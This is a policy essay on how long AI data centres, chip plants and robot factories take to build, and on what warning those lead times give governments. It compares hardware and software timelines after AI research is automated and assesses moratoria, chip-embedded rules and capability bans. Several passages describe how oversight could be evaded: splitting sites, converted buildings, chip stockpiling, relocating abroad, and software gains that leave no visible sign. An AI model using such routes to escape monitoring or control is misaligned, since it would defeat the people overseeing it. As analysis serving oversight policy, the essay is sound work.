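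The size of the head start will depend on whether robots improve gradually or suddenly. If they take over warehouses first, then assembly lines and building sites, each step will fund more robot factories, and much of the changeover could be finished before the last jobs are automated. But if a software advance made robots generally useful in 2028, investors would have had little reason to prepare. Smart Analytics Global expects shipments of only half a million humanoids a year by 2030, and companies that plan for that number will not have built enough factories to make ten million a year.

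## What build times mean for warning and intervention

A company planning to make ten million robots a year could not prepare in secret, because it would have to order machine tools, get permits and clear land. Outsiders could see some of this a year or more before the first robots left the factory. Construction of data centres and power stations gives similar warning. Governments could use that time to decide what to do, but the warning helps only if dangerous AI needs the new equipment.

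### Signs that come before new capacity

The table gives rough figures for American projects, with the earliest signs first.

| Sign | Who can see it | Time before the equipment works |
|---|---|---|
| Power station applies to join the grid | Anyone, in public lists | About 5 years |
| Data centre asks for grid power | The utility, which often keeps the customer's name secret | Often several years |
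| Order for a large gas turbine | Maker and buyer (investors see only total orders) | 3 years or more |
| Order for a lithography machine | ASML and the chipmaker | 2–3 years |
| Order for a power transformer | Maker and buyer | About 2.5 years |
| Permits for a site or its generators | Regulators, and often the public | Usually earlier than land clearing |
| Land clearing | Anyone with satellite images | 8–16 months before the first building runs |
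| Finished roof and cooling units | Anyone with satellite images | 5 months or less |

Cooling units are the hardest part of an AI data center to hide. A rack of AI chips can use over 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as an ordinary server rack, and the equipment that removes the heat has to be outdoors. The sites also employ thousands of construction workers from many companies. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* concludes that the popular comparison between AI development and the Manhattan Project is misleading, because a project of this size is much harder to keep secret.

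Smaller sites would be easier to miss. A company could divide a gigawatt among 50 sites of 20 megawatts each, though it would then have to link them or run separate jobs on them. Converted buildings also give less warning. xAI set up Colossus in an empty factory in 122 days. Permits don't always come before equipment, either. Epoch AI notes that xAI may have installed gas turbines before it had permission to run them.

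Requests for grid power are the earliest sign of new data centres, but also the least reliable. A developer can ask for power in several places and build in only one. Power station developers eventually withdraw about three quarters of the capacity they apply to connect. Nobody has published a comparable figure for data centres, but James Burke, who runs the power company Vistra, thinks speculation by developers has inflated requests across the United States, especially in Texas (Howland 2026, *Midterms provide clarity on data center development*).

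The size of the pipeline supports Burke. In November, the analytics firm Orennia estimated that 191 GW of planned data centres faced new risks after the midterm elections (Wilden 2026, *Data center slowdown would raise risks for utility investments*). That is six to ten times the 20 to 30 GW that Epoch AI expected all American AI data centres to need by late 2027. Most of this capacity can't be due soon, and much of it will probably never be built.

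*Efforts to curb data center speculation gain ground across the US* (Martucci, 2026) describes how utilities and states are trying to discourage speculative requests. One method is a special tariff for very large customers, which can require deposits or minimum payments. If speculators gave up, the remaining requests would be a much better warning sign. Land clearing is already more reliable because it costs real money, but plans still change after that. For example, the developer of the Goodnight site in Texas cut its plans from seven buildings to as few as three or four.

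None of these signs shows what the chips will be used for. Epoch AI says that outsiders often don't know for sure who is using a finished data centre, let alone whether its chips are running existing models for customers or training a new one.

### Why a software advance may give no physical warning

If AI researchers made AI software ten times as efficient on chips that were already running, nobody would need to order turbines or clear land. Electricity use might not change either, since busy chips draw about the same power whatever they compute. When OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model in August, other work took over most of the chips within about a week, so satellite images would not have shown the change.

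AI laboratories hold the useful evidence. Sarma and colleagues call the degree to which AI speeds up AI research the leading indicator most relevant to rapid capability gains, and warn that outsiders relying on indirect signs would estimate it far less reliably than the laboratories themselves. They suggest specific triggers for rethinking plans, such as AI automating more than half of AI research or finishing multiweek software projects alone, and say that yearly assessments would be too slow. But a laboratory has little reason to publish such figures if its competitors don't.

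Anthropic's experience in 2026 shows how late and unclear this kind of warning can be. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's models of 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The review came out on 5 November, 16 weeks later. Outsiders can't check most of METR's evidence because Anthropic withheld information that it said could help other developers move faster.

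Measuring the speed-up is also difficult. Cotra explains that one of Anthropic's thresholds is met when progress is twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. Lorica notes that METR's estimate of the acceleration ranges from a factor of 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how the benchmarks are analysed. Two is in the middle of that range, so people could argue for months about whether the company had crossed the threshold.

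### Two timelines after AI research is automated

Suppose that in month 0 an AI becomes able to do everything AI researchers do, and that reaching superintelligence then requires a tenfold increase in effective compute (computing power multiplied by software efficiency). Nobody knows the true requirement, so the table also shows a hundredfold increase.

| Source of the increase | Months to 10 times | Months to 100 times |
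|---|---|---|
| New chips, with compute growing 2.6-fold a year | 29 | 58 |
| Software, weak returns to research | 13 | 41 |
| Software, strong returns to research | 8 | 12 |

The software rows use the weak and strong returns described earlier, but with the assumption that automation initially makes research four times as fast. The first doubling of efficiency then takes three months instead of twelve. If a shortage of compute for experiments limited the speed-up to twofold, the first doubling alone would take six months. In practice, chips and software would improve together, so superintelligence would arrive sooner than in any single row.

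If capability depends on new hardware, governments have a little over two years in the tenfold case. The last data centres would open around month 29. Their first buildings would take 8 to 16 months to build, so land clearing would begin between months 13 and 21.

| Month | Compute | What outsiders can detect | What governments can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Construction of the sites that will open over the next year | Stop construction, or put rules into new chips |
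| 13 | 2.8 | Land clearing at the slowest of the last sites | Refuse permits and grid connections |
| 21 | 5.3 | Land clearing at the fastest of the last sites | Stop unfinished sites from opening |
| 29 | 10 | Cooling units and heavy power use | Order owners to switch chips off |

Most of these signs would provide little information about month 0. Companies would have ordered nearly all the chipmaking equipment before AI research was automated, because chip plants and their tools have long lead times. A careful observer could therefore predict how much compute was coming without knowing that it had become much more dangerous. The government would still need information from inside a laboratory to learn of the danger.

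**If capability depends only on software**, the same tenfold gain takes eight months when returns are strong.

| Month | Software efficiency | What outsiders can detect | What governments can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Nothing, unless staff or inspectors report it | Limit the company's research, using powers they already have |
| 3 | 2 | A sharp speed-up, if the company files quarterly reports | The same, if they act within weeks |
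| 5 | 4 | Better products, if the company releases them | Restrict access or switch chips off |
| 8 | 10 | Possibly still nothing | Try to contain a system that already exists |

METR spent eleven weeks on its investigation at Anthropic. If an equally long investigation began in month 0, software would be almost twice as efficient by the end of it, and no one would yet have made a decision. New legislation would take longer. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to halt data centre construction in March 2026, and Congress had not passed it by early December. In the software timeline, a government could use only the powers and inspectors it had before month 0.

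A company might also choose to tell the government at once, which would give officials several months to act even without any physical sign. Planning for the short timeline mainly means making sure someone has a duty to report and someone else has the authority to respond.

### Rules built into new chips

Chip hardware could enforce some of the rules. A chip might report its location, or not work in a large cluster without a licence. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in 2025, would require advanced chips to have a way of verifying their location before they are exported. Few companies make such chips, so a government with influence over Nvidia, TSMC and their main competitors could get these features into most new ones.

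A rule for new chips spreads faster when total compute is growing faster. If compute keeps growing at its recent rate and owners retire a fifth of their chips each year, chips that follow the rule will provide 90% of all compute after two years. If production only replaced retired chips, that would take eleven and a half years. A government that limited chip production would therefore also slow the spread of the rule.

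A 90% share could also be falsely reassuring. Of the equivalent of about 50 million H100s in use in December 2026, about 33 million would still be running without the rule two years later. A laboratory with 5% of today's compute has the equivalent of 2.5 million H100s, so the old chips could supply 13 such laboratories. Better software would also make each old chip more useful.

Any delay before the rule takes effect makes this worse. If designers needed a year to change their chips, the uncovered stock would first grow from 50 million to 130 million. Where the rule doesn't need new circuits, governments could shorten the wait by requiring owners to retrofit existing chips with a software update. But an owner could refuse the update more easily than remove a rule built into the hardware.

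### Halting construction

The most direct proposal to limit hardware is Sanders's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, a U.S. Senate bill. It would cover sites where companies develop or run AI models at scale, and any site above 20 megawatts whose racks can draw at least 20 kilowatts each or use liquid cooling. Nobody could build or upgrade such a site until Congress passed laws that required federal approval of AI products, protected workers and consumers, gave affected communities the power to reject projects, and expressly ended the moratorium.

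Because the ban applies to work already under way, compute would stop growing almost immediately. A milder version might let companies finish the sites they had started, which would take another 12 to 18 months. Compute would grow between 2.6-fold and 4.2-fold in that time if the recent rate continued. Eighteen months is more than half of the time available in the hardware timeline.

Existing data centres could keep operating and their software could keep improving, so in the software timeline the moratorium would do almost nothing to delay superintelligence. Its effect on chips inside existing buildings is less clear, because the bill doesn't define "upgrading". If replacing an old chip with a new one counts as upgrading, today's capacity would slowly shrink. If it doesn't, the owner of a site full of A100s could nearly triple the site's computing power without using more electricity.

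The bill would also improve public information about data centres by requiring the Secretary of Energy to publish quarterly reports on each site's electricity use, infrastructure needs and finances. The Secretary could inspect sites to check this information. But the reports wouldn't have to include the number of chips or what they are used for, so they would be more useful for anticipating new hardware than for detecting a software advance.

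Limits on the compute that laboratories use for research could act on software as well. METR attributes about 80% of Anthropic's current acceleration to AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, replies that a company whose researchers became more productive would also buy more compute for experiments. Allowing for that reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half, by Tadepalli's calculation. The model behind it, from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, is

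$$\text{software progress} \propto (\text{research labour})^{0.55} \times (\text{research compute})^{0.45}$$

In this model, cutting research compute by three quarters would slow progress by about 46%. That delay would be useful, but a roughly threefold increase in AI labour could offset it. The cut would also be difficult to enforce, since the same chips can switch between running experiments and serving customers within a day. Tadepalli's argument is plausible, but it depends partly on how much a company would have expanded its research compute without AI, which outsiders can't observe.

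### Local restrictions

Local opposition may stop more projects than Congress does. *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* (Martucci, 2026) reports that opposition and shortages of labour and equipment now threaten even high-profile projects from large technology companies. Orennia considers 191 GW newly at risk, mostly in Texas, Ohio and Georgia.

A county's refusal usually changes where a data centre goes, so one refusal has little effect on total compute. Many refusals could reduce it if they covered most of the places with enough land, gas and transmission lines. Even then, local rules apply mostly to sites that haven't opened, and a county has no practical way to judge whether a laboratory's latest model is dangerous. Opponents usually worry about electricity bills, water and noise, and a developer who addresses those concerns can build as much compute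 as before.

### Banning capabilities directly

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would apply to AI systems regardless of the hardware they run on. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence to include systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The bill would pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had set rules. Companies would then have to submit plans before development and get approval before public release, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

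This approach could work in both timelines, because the ban covers systems a company uses only internally. It also covers six "precursor" traits, the first being the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) objects that the sponsors say current models can automate AI research, so the bill would outlaw systems already in use.

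That is a fair criticism of the drafting, but a trigger that waited for clear proof of danger might leave only a few months to intervene. The sponsors need a threshold that ordinary products don't cross and that a laboratory would reach well before superintelligence. METR's wide range for Anthropic suggests nobody can yet measure acceleration well enough to set that threshold with confidence. Casar has since proposed a narrower bill against recursive self-improvement and hopes some Republicans will support it.

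The broader bill allows prison terms of up to 20 years for some violations, but it is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress (Cappelletti 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). Penalties would deter companies only if the new department could find violations. The department would need staff inside the laboratories, or reliable reports from employees, because satellite images can't show that an approved model has started to redesign itself.

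### Limiting robots and factories

Governments would have more time to act on the growth of automated industry. Binder expects four to five years between full automation and the first doubling of energy output, and most of the machines needed for that doubling would have to be built during that time. A government could license robot factories, limit the land and power available to automated plants, or require people to approve new production lines. The moratorium bill calls for laws to share the gains from robotics with workers, but it does not limit the number of robots or factories.

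Industrial growth would look harmless for much of this period. The next table applies Binder's simple model of a new automated sector, assuming a self-reproduction rate of 0.6 a year and $3 of capital per dollar of yearly output.

| Automated output compared with the old economy's | Years, investing 13% of GDP | Years, investing 1% |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth | 1.4 | 4.9 |
| A quarter | 2.5 | 6.4 |
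| Half | 3.4 | 7.5 |
| Equal | 4.5 | 8.7 |

A government that waited until automated factories made a quarter as much as the rest of the economy would have 2 years left with heavy investment and 2.3 with light investment. The slower start under light investment delays that point but adds only 0.3 years after it, because by then the sector grows mainly by reinvesting its own output. Limits would also get harder to impose as factory owners became richer and more people depended on what the factories made.

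Early limits would probably work best on scarce parts. Sales of precision gears, or of the grinding machines needed to make them, would show how fast robot production could grow. However, Chinese companies make nearly all of today's humanoid robots, so American limits alone would cover very little of the supply. Limits on robots also wouldn't stop AI from doing harm through software.

### The case against relying on delay

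Companies can stockpile chips before a rule takes effect. In 2023, the Financial Times reported that Chinese technology companies had ordered $5 billion of Nvidia chips, partly because they feared tighter American export controls. Chip factories were close to full capacity in 2026, so stockpiling could not quickly raise total supply. It would instead move chips to the companies most worried about the rule, which might well be the ones with the most to lose from it.

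Companies can also build elsewhere. A signal takes about a twentieth of a second to travel from Texas to Tokyo, while a model may need ten seconds to write a long answer, so most customers wouldn't notice the distance. Electricity is a stricter limit. Epoch AI estimates that 30 GW of data centres would use about 2.5% of China's power, but 25% of Japan's, half of France's and 90% of Britain's. The whole American industry could not easily move to a European country, but one laboratory could. A laboratory with the equivalent of 2.5 million H100s, at 1.4 kilowatts each, would need 3.5 GW, or about 6% of France's power.

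Moving abroad would still take time, because a new gigawatt site has typically taken 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction, according to Epoch AI. To prevent such moves, the moratorium bill would ban exports of AI hardware to countries without comparable laws. The ban would work best against countries that can't get chips elsewhere.

Rival states are a more serious problem. If the United States had five times as much compute as a rival and stopped adding more, while the rival's stock grew 2.6-fold a year, the lead would disappear in about 20 months. President Trump says "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and opposes international control of AI. Casar acknowledges that some people, including some in the technology industry, object to a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. The moratorium bill quotes the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic as willing to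 support a slowdown if others slowed down too.

This problem is easier to solve because each country could count the other's large data centres from space. Neither could check software this way, so an agreement to stop building would be easier to verify than one to stop research, even though the research might be more dangerous. Representative Ro Khanna has called for an agreement with China on basic inspections and safety standards, which could cover some of what satellites miss.

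Delay is also much less useful if companies spend it building. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt of servers costs about $44 billion. Once installed, the servers earn far more each year than they cost to run. Stopping a project before construction costs its developer some deposits and design work. Shutting it down afterwards would forfeit billions of dollars a year, and the owner, its lenders and its customers would all have reason to fight the shutdown.

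Power stations make the commitment even longer. Gas plants can run for decades, and most American utilities earn a regulated profit on what they build, which gives them a reason to build more. If an AI company closed its data centre after five years, the utility would still want someone to pay for the plant, and would have good reason to look for another AI company to buy its power.
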